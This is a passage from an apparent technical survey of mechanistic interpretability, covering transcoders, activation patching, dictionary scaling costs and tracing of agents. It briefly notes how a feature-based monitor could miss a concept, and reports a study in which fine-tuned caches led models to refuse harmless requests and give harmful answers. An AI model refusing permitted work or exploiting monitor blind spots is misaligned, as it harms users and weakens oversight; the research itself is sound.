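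The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the most likely token came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the influence was spread fairly evenly across layers.

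The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a line of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had similar effects in a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features. It connects early features for individual tokens almost directly to the answer, which suggests that the model recites the line from memory.

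Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the per-layer transcoders could be the ones adding a false step. The two dictionaries for Gemma also came from different developers, and differences in training may account for part of the gap. Per-layer transcoders are also not reliably better. In the comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues, they predicted the direction of effects about as well, and the largest per-layer transcoders accumulated errors slightly faster over several layers.

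The result matters most when a cross-layer graph seems to show that a model answers from memory, because the model may be taking steps that the transcoder leaves out. It casts less doubt on the Texas finding, because the Texas step appeared despite the bias and replacing it changed the answer as predicted.

### Replications on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the method on models that anyone can download. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests it on how GPT-2 small completes the dates of a war. Earlier researchers had partly worked out the circuit for this task by hand. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder whose replacement model matched 59% of GPT-2's tokens. It used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to find influential features, and about 100 other prompts with different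 years to see what those features do.

Many of the features promote later years, as expected, and some unexpectedly distinguish odd from even numbers. But the details differ from the earlier account, in which neurons adjust their effect to the starting year. One of the most influential features mostly promotes years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another has an effect only when the starting year is between 6 and 14. A graph for 1711 can therefore make a feature look like a general "greater than" feature when it works only for a narrow range of starting years.

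*The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, is a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. By then, separate groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, although the behaviours in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. Users had also generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website.

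The review compares designs by their replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens and not from error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones in GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but the gap was not dramatic. A replacement model that matches GPT-2's output more closely does not necessarily give a more complete graph. Further training reduced the KL divergence between one replacement model's predictions and GPT-2's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the model's replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

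The review also points out that an attribution graph describes a single run, such as adding 57 and 39, rather than the model's general algorithm for addition. Other work suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs break this up into lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. These features may give the right result on every prompt while hiding the structure that connects them.

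### Planning in Qwen-3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far, tests whether Haiku's planning also occurs in other models. They used per-layer transcoders to trace five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a word causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write suitable text leading up to it (backward planning).

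Suppose a model processing "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". The next word is "is" regardless of the capital, so the representation does not help the model choose that word, and the second condition is not met.

The simplest task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" when it was right, but the two smallest never wrote "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

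The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", before the model had written "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had succeeded, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to produce anyway. Multiplying random features did not help.

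The planned word seems to influence the choice of article largely through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers repeated the experiment with the model's other features held fixed, so that the "accountant" feature could only affect the score of "an" directly, the effects were much weaker. The same planning features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models have a weaker version of the mechanism.

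The results for poetry were different. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model retrieves features for the required sound from the end of the first line and produces a rhyming word.

To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning. The researchers then removed the last word of each new line and had the steered model finish it again. The model reached the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the line written under steering, so the new line did not lead up to the rhyme any better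 than the original.

This does not contradict the result for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues examined individual poems closely and found planned words in about half of them, while Hanna and Ameisen averaged over many couplets. The automatic rule for finding rhyme features in Qwen also missed a fair number, which may have weakened the steering.

In a few couplets, features for a specific word were active shortly before the model wrote it, which hints at planning over shorter distances. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features on 100 children's stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night". The effect depended heavily on how strongly they steered.

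## Cost and unexplained remainder as models grow

The largest model in Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning has 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. Some of the difficulties at that size are expenses that a larger budget or better automation can remove, but others are errors that persist or shrink very slowly no matter how much a laboratory spends.

### Patching a 70-billion-parameter model

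*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied activation patching to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the right letter, A, B, C or D. It did so 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family managed only 26%, about as often as guessing, so the smaller model would have been of little use for studying this task.

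The researchers started with a measurement that needs only one run per prompt. They converted each head's and MLP's output into logits, then subtracted the average logit for A to D from the logit for the right letter. The difference is the component's direct contribution to the right answer. Over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 heads and MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. The researchers then patched all 45 at once with activations from a question that had a different answer, and the model mostly switched to that question's letter.

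When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, which the team could not fully explain. Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect because it moves information about the correct answer's text to the last token, where later heads use it to choose the letter.

The researchers guessed that these later "correct letter" heads look for the Nth item in a list. Three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve their effect, so the researchers changed the prompts to test what those dimensions represent. Replacing line breaks with semicolons made little difference. When the options had random letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed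 to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the letters A to D.

Chinchilla's size caused little trouble in this study. Standard methods found the components, but the explanation of what they compute held only partly, which also happens in models as small as GPT-2. The study covered only six topics, all ones on which Chinchilla does well, and it did not examine how the model knows the answers. Later patching work has not necessarily used larger models. The largest model in the 2026 experiments by Zhang, Zheng and Wang on correcting gradient estimates was Qwen3-32B, which is less than half Chinchilla's size.

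### Dictionaries for commercial models

In early 2024, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the active features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were interpretable, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour as their labels implied. In a few case studies, gradient estimates of the features' effects correlated at 0.8 with the measured effects of setting the features to zero.

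In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead (they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million in use. A month later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead. They had initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct some of the remaining error. Dead features therefore look like a problem that better training can mostly solve.

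Both of these dictionaries describe a single layer. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those features cover every layer, so Haiku had fewer features for the whole model than Sonnet had for one layer.

The dictionaries openly released over the next two years were for smaller models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Most of these dictionaries have up to about 256,000 features, and some at four chosen layers have a million. The release included cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) published software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested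 it on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) released a cross-layer transcoder for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B.

### How large a cross-layer transcoder gets

Cross-layer transcoders have lagged behind other dictionaries because their size grows with the square of the model's depth. In a model with L layers and a residual stream of width d, a transcoder with N features per layer has N·d·L encoder weights, because each feature needs d weights to read the stream.

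Each feature also needs d weights for every layer it writes to. A feature at the first layer writes to L layers, one at the second writes to L − 1, and so on down to 1. These numbers add up to L(L + 1)/2, so

encoder = N · d · L

decoder = N · d · L(L + 1)/2

For GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer, the total is 49,152 × 768 × (12 + 78), or about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as the model has. The table applies the formula to other models. The last two rows are hypothetical and, like the GPT-2 row, assume 64 features for each number in the stream.

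| Model | Layers | Width | Features per layer | Transcoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 49,152 | 3.4 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 20 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 94 billion |
| A.X K2 | 61 | 7,168 | 458,752 | 6.4 trillion |
| Invented model | 100 | 12,288 | 786,432 | 50 trillion |

The transcoder for Qwen3-8B has only eight features for each dimension of the residual stream, which limits its size. With 64 per dimension, it would have about 750 billion weights.

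At two bytes each, 50 trillion weights take up 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory. A frontier developer could afford this, but a university laboratory could not.

Several designs avoid the growth or reduce its cost:

- Per-layer transcoders write only to their own layer, so they need 2·N·d·L weights. For the invented model, that is 1.9 trillion instead of 50 trillion. The drawback is duplicate features.
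- McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders, dictionaries that cover several layers at once, on only four layers of each Gemma model. With N features at each of the four layers, such a dictionary needs 14·N·d weights, or 135 billion for the invented model, but it says nothing about the steps in between.
- Sparse computation skips the features that are inactive on a token. In Gemma Scope 2, this made the amount of computation grow roughly in line with depth instead of with its square, although the number of weights still grows with the square. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster in this way.
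- Starting from finished single-layer dictionaries saves training time. McDougall and colleagues choose features layer by layer and skip those that closely match one they have already chosen.

McDougall and colleagues also add a skip connection, a linear map from an MLP's input to its output, so that the features only have to account for the part of the output that the linear map can't. This improves the reconstruction and makes attribution graphs smaller, but the number of decoder weights still grows in the same way.

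Training a dictionary also takes a lot of storage, because researchers usually save the model's activations to disk first so they can reuse them many times. For Llama 3.2 1B, the activations for 300 million tokens took up about 20 terabytes, which Draye and colleagues compressed to around 4. Training the transcoder took 17 hours on eight H100s. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the first Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters in total.

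These costs are high, but they fall as software improves and hardware gets cheaper. Open cross-layer transcoders went from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one in less than a year and a half.

### Labelling millions of features

Spending one minute on each of Haiku's 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more features. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

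Language models now do most of the feature labelling. The software by Draye and colleagues runs about 10 million tokens through the model being studied to collect examples for every feature, and many machines can do this in parallel. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a description fits the text that activates the feature, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

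Automatic grading can favor descriptions that are too broad, and this bias gets worse as dictionaries grow because features become more specific. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" can score well because it covers every case in which the feature is active, although it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. Checking for this takes a lot of compute, because the grader has to look at many passages that match the description but may not activate the feature. McDougall and colleagues included passages on which the feature is inactive, and found that rarer features scored slightly higher. But if those passages are chosen at random, few of them will contain "stop", and the broad description will still look accurate.

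Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the features with their descriptions. They used a simple program to predict each feature's activation in GPT-2 small from short patterns of tokens, rebuilt the residual stream from these predictions, and ran the rest of the model on it. This explained more of the model's behaviour than pairs of neighbouring words do, though that is a weak baseline. The program could only express simple patterns, so a language model would probably predict the activations better, but it would need much more compute.

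Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In the 2026 software, users still group the features, connect the groups, and decide which ones to suppress or strengthen, while the program runs the experiments. Feature labels alone are a weak basis for these decisions, since Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar-looking features barely better than chance from their text examples.

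An AI agent could test a feature by suppressing it and measuring the effect, which takes computing time but no human judgement. Reading graphs is therefore likely to keep requiring less human labour. It is less clear how anyone would check an agent's summary of a graph with tens of thousands of edges, since the published graphs don't come with known correct interpretations.

### Open weights without dictionaries

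Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights or published its size, and Templeton and colleagues left the units off some of their plots for commercial and safety reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat their experiments.

Outsiders now have models close to the frontier. Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* places its performance slightly behind that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

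The gap in dictionaries is much wider. The largest model in Gemma Scope 2 is about 1% of the size of Kimi K3, and Qwen3-8B is about 0.3%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. An outside researcher with enough hardware can patch its heads, but would have to train a dictionary before tracing its features. If the first Gemma Scope is any guide, a full set of dictionaries might take a noticeable fraction of the compute that trained the model. The obstacle is mostly money, and a company, a government or a group of universities could pay for it.

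### The part that dictionaries miss

A dictionary trained with more compute can still be inaccurate. The usual test is to replace the model's activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text. This is measured by the increase in cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

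Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero, which destroys the model's predictions. Against this baseline, the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

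The two figures describe the same experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18. Then

recovered = (12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 98.2%

Now suppose that ten times as much training compute lowers the loss of a model this good by 0.18. The reconstruction then cancels the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute. The first measure tends to give high scores because its baseline is a broken model, which almost any reconstruction beats. The second is more useful for judging a reconstruction of a frontier model, because the model's most recent gains in ability come from the last small reductions in loss.

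The 10% figure does not mean that the dictionary explains only a tenth of GPT-4's computation. It also dates from 2024, and training methods have improved since. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, from 2025, repeats the figure and tries a different remedy, adapting the model to its dictionary. This can reduce the loss, but the dictionary then describes an altered model.

More features help less and less. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries for the share of variance left unexplained, given n features in total and k active on each token:

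unexplained = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not contain n, so it sets a floor that adding features cannot lower.

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained, 32 active | Unexplained, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

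By this formula, a dictionary 60 times as large would reduce the unexplained share only from 30% to 25% with 32 active features. The last two rows go far beyond the sizes that the researchers tested, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Allowing more active features lowers the floor on the unexplained share but adds nodes to every graph. As the number of active features approaches the width of the stream, reconstruction becomes trivial and the features stop being useful.

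Gao and colleagues suggest that the error floor may come from structure in the activations that a sum of a few features doesn't capture, or from unstructured noise. If the model ignores this noise, losing it does no harm. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. For larger models, the error also falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. On this evidence, the unexplained remainder grows with model size unless the method changes.

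Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. With ten active features in every layer, the figure was 5 to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method instead shares a budget of 360 active features across all 36 layers and gives more to the difficult ones, so layer 16 gets about 14 and the last layer gets one. This reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and slightly increased it in the last nine layers. Templeton and colleagues had chosen Sonnet's middle layer because they expected abstract features there, so the dictionaries may be least accurate where the most interesting computation happens.

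### Errors that add up across layers

The 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from replacing the activation at one layer. A replacement model uses a transcoder to approximate every MLP, so errors build up from layer to layer. Because of these errors, the transcoder also receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

In a simple model of how error accumulates with depth, each layer adds an error of length 1 to the residual stream, and later layers pass it on unchanged. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their combined length grows with the square root of the number of layers, to about 3.5 after 12 layers and 10 after 100. If they all point the same way, it grows in proportion to the number of layers, to 12 after 12 layers and 100 after 100. Real layers can also amplify or dampen errors, so these numbers are only illustrations.

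Error nodes stop this build-up on a single prompt by adding back the saved reconstruction errors, but those errors no longer match the activations once a researcher suppresses a feature. Putting more compute into the dictionary makes the errors smaller, but they add up over more layers in a deeper model.

### Concepts too rare for a dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that concepts that appear more often in the training text are more likely to have features. A dictionary with N live features has an even chance of including a concept that appears slightly less than once in N tokens. For the largest dictionary,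 that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The cost of training rises faster than the number of features, because it is roughly the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. If every feature has to appear a fixed number of times before the dictionary learns it, the number of tokens must grow in line with the number of features, and the cost grows with its square. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is a factor of 83, so

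83² ≈ 7,000 times the compute

Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in GPT-4, where the tokens needed rose with the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, 83 times as many features would take 83 to the power 1.65, or about 1,500, times the compute. They expect this trend to break down because each feature would get less and less data to learn from.

Enough compute could therefore find rare concepts in principle, but the amount needed may be more than anyone can supply. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all of Sonnet's features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. Both groups suggested building the dictionary from many experts, only a few of which would run on each token.

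A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A researcher looking for a single feature with the right label would miss the concept, as would a monitor that tracks only such a feature.

### Experts that change from prompt to prompt

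In each layer that has experts, A.X K2 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token. There are about 410 trillion possible combinations, so two tokens will often go through different ones.

In a mixture-of-experts model, activation patching still works on the experts' combined output, because every run produces a combined output. Patching a single expert is harder to interpret. If the model uses eight experts per token, and expert 17 is active in the clean run but not in the corrupted run, the corrupted run has no output from expert 17 to replace. Adding the output from the clean run creates a mixture of nine experts, which the model never uses.

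Gradient-based estimates can miss the effect of switching from one expert to another. Suppose the router, which chooses the experts, scores its eighth choice 1.02 and its ninth 1.00. A patch that lowers the eighth choice's score by 0.05 replaces that expert with the ninth, which may change the output abruptly. Attribution patching leaves out this change because its gradient is calculated with the same eight experts selected. Exact patching includes the change, so more computing time can correct this error.

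In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can train a dictionary on a whole layer or on a single expert. A transcoder needs only a layer's input and output, so it can cover all the experts together, but its features then have to imitate the router's choices as well as the experts' computations. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies individual experts instead. A separate dictionary for each expert would get less data, since a routed expert in A.X K2 handles only one token in 32 on average, and rare concepts would be even harder to learn.

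Researchers could also treat the choice of experts as fixed when tracing, as they do with attention weights. The graph would then show what the chosen experts contributed but not why the router chose them. This gap may be easier to fill than the one for attention, because an expert's score is usually a weighted sum of the residual stream's values at one token, while an attention score depends on pairs of features at two tokens. Researchers can therefore split an expert's score into one contribution per feature. The split would still include an error term, and if a model uses the eight highest-scoring experts and the eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, a small error is enough to change which of the two it uses.

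## Behaviour that spans long texts and many steps

Some difficulties come from the behaviour under study and would remain in a small model. Patching works cleanly on the Mary and John sentence because the two prompts have the same length, the answer is a single token, only one name is correct, and the text stays fixed while the researcher changes the activations. None of these conditions holds when even a 3-billion-parameter model writes a page of reasoning.

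| Assumption | Written reasoning | Conversation | Agents that use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched texts of equal length | Two runs soon differ in wording and length | A different reply draws a different next message | A different action returns a different page or file |
| One decisive token | The answer takes shape over thousands of tokens | A position can form over several replies | An early mistake can cause a failure many steps later |
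| One right answer | Many routes lead to the same result | Many replies are acceptable | Several actions can complete the task |
| A fixed text | The model reads its own earlier sentences | It also reads the user's reactions | It also reads the results of its actions |

Reasoning traces and agent runs can be very long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model whose solutions to hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs and had people mark the earliest decisive error in each. In the median case, that error came 48 recorded steps before the end of the run.

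Matched pairs are also hard to build. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter web agent that sometimes tries to use page elements that don't exist. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action and removed that action from its list of options. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases, and the original and altered runs stopped being comparable after a single step.

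Patching showed that the list of options influences the choice, but the agent did not always depend on the list. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history. Changing sets of attention heads and MLPs fixed at most 8.9% of the invented actions. Steering along a probe's direction fixed 85% and broke 7% of valid actions, but lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the options.

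### One decision over 5,000 tokens

Suppose an agent is checking the accounts of a company that has paid one invoice twice. The agent reads files, writes notes, and after 5,000 tokens either emails the manager about the error or files the accounts as correct. It reports the error in half of its runs, and a researcher wants to know what inside the model causes the difference.

The researcher could create the corrupted prompt by changing the second invoice's number so that both payments are legitimate. The two prompts would have the same length, but patching would mostly show how the agent notices the duplicate, and an agent can notice an error without reporting it. The agent would also write different notes in the two runs, so token 3,000 in one would have no counterpart in the other.

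Forcing both runs to contain the same notes would line up the positions. But in the corrupted run, those notes would refer to a duplicate that isn't there. If they already included "I should tell the manager", the model would only have to read the decision from the text.

The researcher could also compare two runs on the original prompt, one that reported the error and one that didn't. Their activations are identical until the first sampled token that differs, so patching the prompt would change nothing. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) instead copies the residual stream from one step of an answer into the same step of another run on the same prompt, then lets the model continue. Steps with the same number may still correspond near the start of an answer, but not after 3,000 tokens of different notes.

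Choosing a site to patch is just as difficult. Patching the last token before the agent picks a tool would find the components that write the choice, even if the agent had made it much earlier. An earlier patch can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, so the researcher has to let the agent finish its run, and repeat this many times. With a reporting rate near 50%, it takes about 200 runs with the patch and 200 without it for a change of ten percentage points to be twice its standard error. If each run starts halfway through, with 2,500 tokens left, testing one site takes 400 × 2,500 = 1 million tokens.

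Every available metric also leaves something out:

| Metric | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Logit difference between the email tool and the filing tool | A warning written into the accounts, or a question to the user |
| Probability of a prepared report compared with a prepared all-clear | Reports in other words |
| KL divergence averaged over all tokens | Whether the changed tokens matter |
| Share of runs that a judge model counts as reporting | Small effects, and cases the judge gets wrong |
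| Movement along a direction in the activations | Whether the agent acts differently |

Averaging a patch's effect over a long text can be especially misleading. If a patch changes the prediction at one decisive token by a KL divergence of 2 and leaves the other 4,999 alone, the average is 0.0004. A patch that slightly alters the style, with a divergence of 0.01 at every token, has an average 25 times higher.

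### Cutting the behaviour into single-token decisions

One solution is to design a task that meets the old assumptions. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave agents a workspace with three items and a one-line request, such as a request to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The agent had to reply with one line that either acted or asked a question. Each request had a clear version and an ambiguous version, with the same instructions but different workspace contents.

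The researchers considered 13 model families and found five suitable, because these sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes acted. They learned a direction that separates asking from acting and shifted the activation at the last prompt token along it. This turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most one case in 74.

These figures required pushing the activation well beyond its average value when the model acts. Setting it to that average, which is closer to what a patch does, changed only 12 to 20% of cases in four families and 75% in the fifth. The direction clearly affects the choice, but the high success rates reflect strong steering and don't measure how much the normal signal contributes.

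Results for a single decision may not extend to the next step. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), patching the last prompt token at layer 24 made a model call a tool on every held-out prompt that would normally get a text reply. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), patching between 80 pairs of agent runs in Qwen3-32B changed what a probe could read at a later step. But the agent's next tool call never shifted towards the other run's at the two layers where the researchers checked it.

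Researchers can also divide longer reasoning into decisions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, May 2026) used logic puzzles in which models apply rules to known facts, both written as letters. The models were least certain at tokens where they chose a fact, stopped choosing facts, or chose a rule. For each kind of decision, the researchers built prompt pairs of equal length that called for different choices. They fixed the text up to the decision and measured the logit difference there.

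The experiments covered five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Patching about 3% of the attention heads for each kind of decision restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and roughly 60 to 85% for stopping. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their function was spread across more heads, probably including backups.

Nguyen and colleagues also disabled heads while the models wrote freely. Removing about 3% of heads, chosen from all three roles, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps almost to zero, while removing the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. The models often kept the format of a proof without reasoning correctly. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell. Some of the damage may come from setting the heads' outputs to zero, which can produce activations the model never normally has.

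With this method, patching still gives causal evidence about each decision. It does not show how a choice in step 3 affects step 30, because the forced text stops a wrong choice from changing what follows. It also depends on puzzles whose important tokens are easy to identify. In the accounting agent's notes, many uncertain tokens would reflect only a choice between two synonyms.

### Circuits for an agent's memory

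The agent memory systems in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) split their work into three model calls. The first extracts facts from a conversation (Write), the second decides whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts (Manage), and the third answers using those facts (Read). The researchers ended each prompt partway through a structured reply, so that the next token would be the start of a fact, the name of an operation or the start of an answer.

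They traced features with per-layer transcoders in four Qwen-3 models, using 200 graphs per operation and model. They then set the ten features that recurred most often to zero on held-out prompts. The table shows how much more this changed the probability of the model's own answer token than setting random features to zero did.

| Model size | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
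| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The smallest model has a detectable circuit for managing memories but none for extracting or using them. It can therefore issue a valid "update" command that overwrites a fact about a car with an unrelated one about hiking. The circuits do not always appear in this order. Under a second memory system that requires more structured output, the smallest model also had a detectable Write circuit.

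In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing 100 Write features instead of ten raised the score from 0.224 to 0.358, so a fixed number of features covers less of the computation there than in smaller models. The lower scores in larger models therefore don't mean that their circuits are weaker.

Mao and colleagues then used the circuits to diagnose wrong answers. They removed each operation's features during the final Read call and blamed the operation whose removal lowered the answer's probability most. On 193 failures of the 8-billion-parameter model, this method matched the assigned cause 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the whole record. The difference is only about six cases, and a language model had helped assign the causes.

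Removing features tests cause and effect within a single call. The diagnosis of the Write error is more indirect, because that error happened in an earlier call that the test doesn't rerun. Tracing one call at a time also cannot follow a fact from the conversation into storage and back out.

### Patching between two models

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, October 2026) runs two models on the same prompt, so it doesn't need a corrupted prompt. A transformer saves the keys and values it computes for each token so that later tokens can attend to them without recomputing them. In a standard transformer, the processing of earlier tokens affects later ones only through this key-value (KV) cache.

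Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They then gave each original model the cache from its fine-tuned version and let it write an answer, and they also did the reverse. These swaps resemble denoising and noising, but both models receive the same prompt, so every position lines up.

When the original model used a fine-tuned model's cache, it generally picked up habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. It also picked up much of the tendency to give harmful answers. One model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model did so 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer, so they seem to depend on the fine-tuned weights while the model writes.

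To find the important positions, the researchers moved the cache over one token at a time, with the answer text fixed. They averaged the KL divergence over the answer's tokens and calculated

score = D_base / (D_base + D_tuned)

where D_base is the patched model's divergence from the original model and D_tuned is its divergence from the fine-tuned one. A score of 0 matches the original and 1 matches the fine-tuned model. The largest jumps came at a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the markers around the user's message.

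The score can hide damage. For example, invented divergences of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same score, 0.75, as divergences of 6 and 2, when the patched model resembles neither. The main experiment avoids this problem by counting how often the behaviour appears in freely written answers, which makes it strong causal evidence.

That evidence is coarse, because each swap changes every layer at once. The results also depend on how the model was trained. One model trained at the standard learning rate to answer in German stopped doing so when given the original model's cache. When trained at ten times that rate, it still gave 64% of its answers in German. Applying the method to the accounting agent would require a second version with a different reporting habit. The comparison would explain the difference between the versions rather than why one version reports only half the time.

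### Tracing towards a direction

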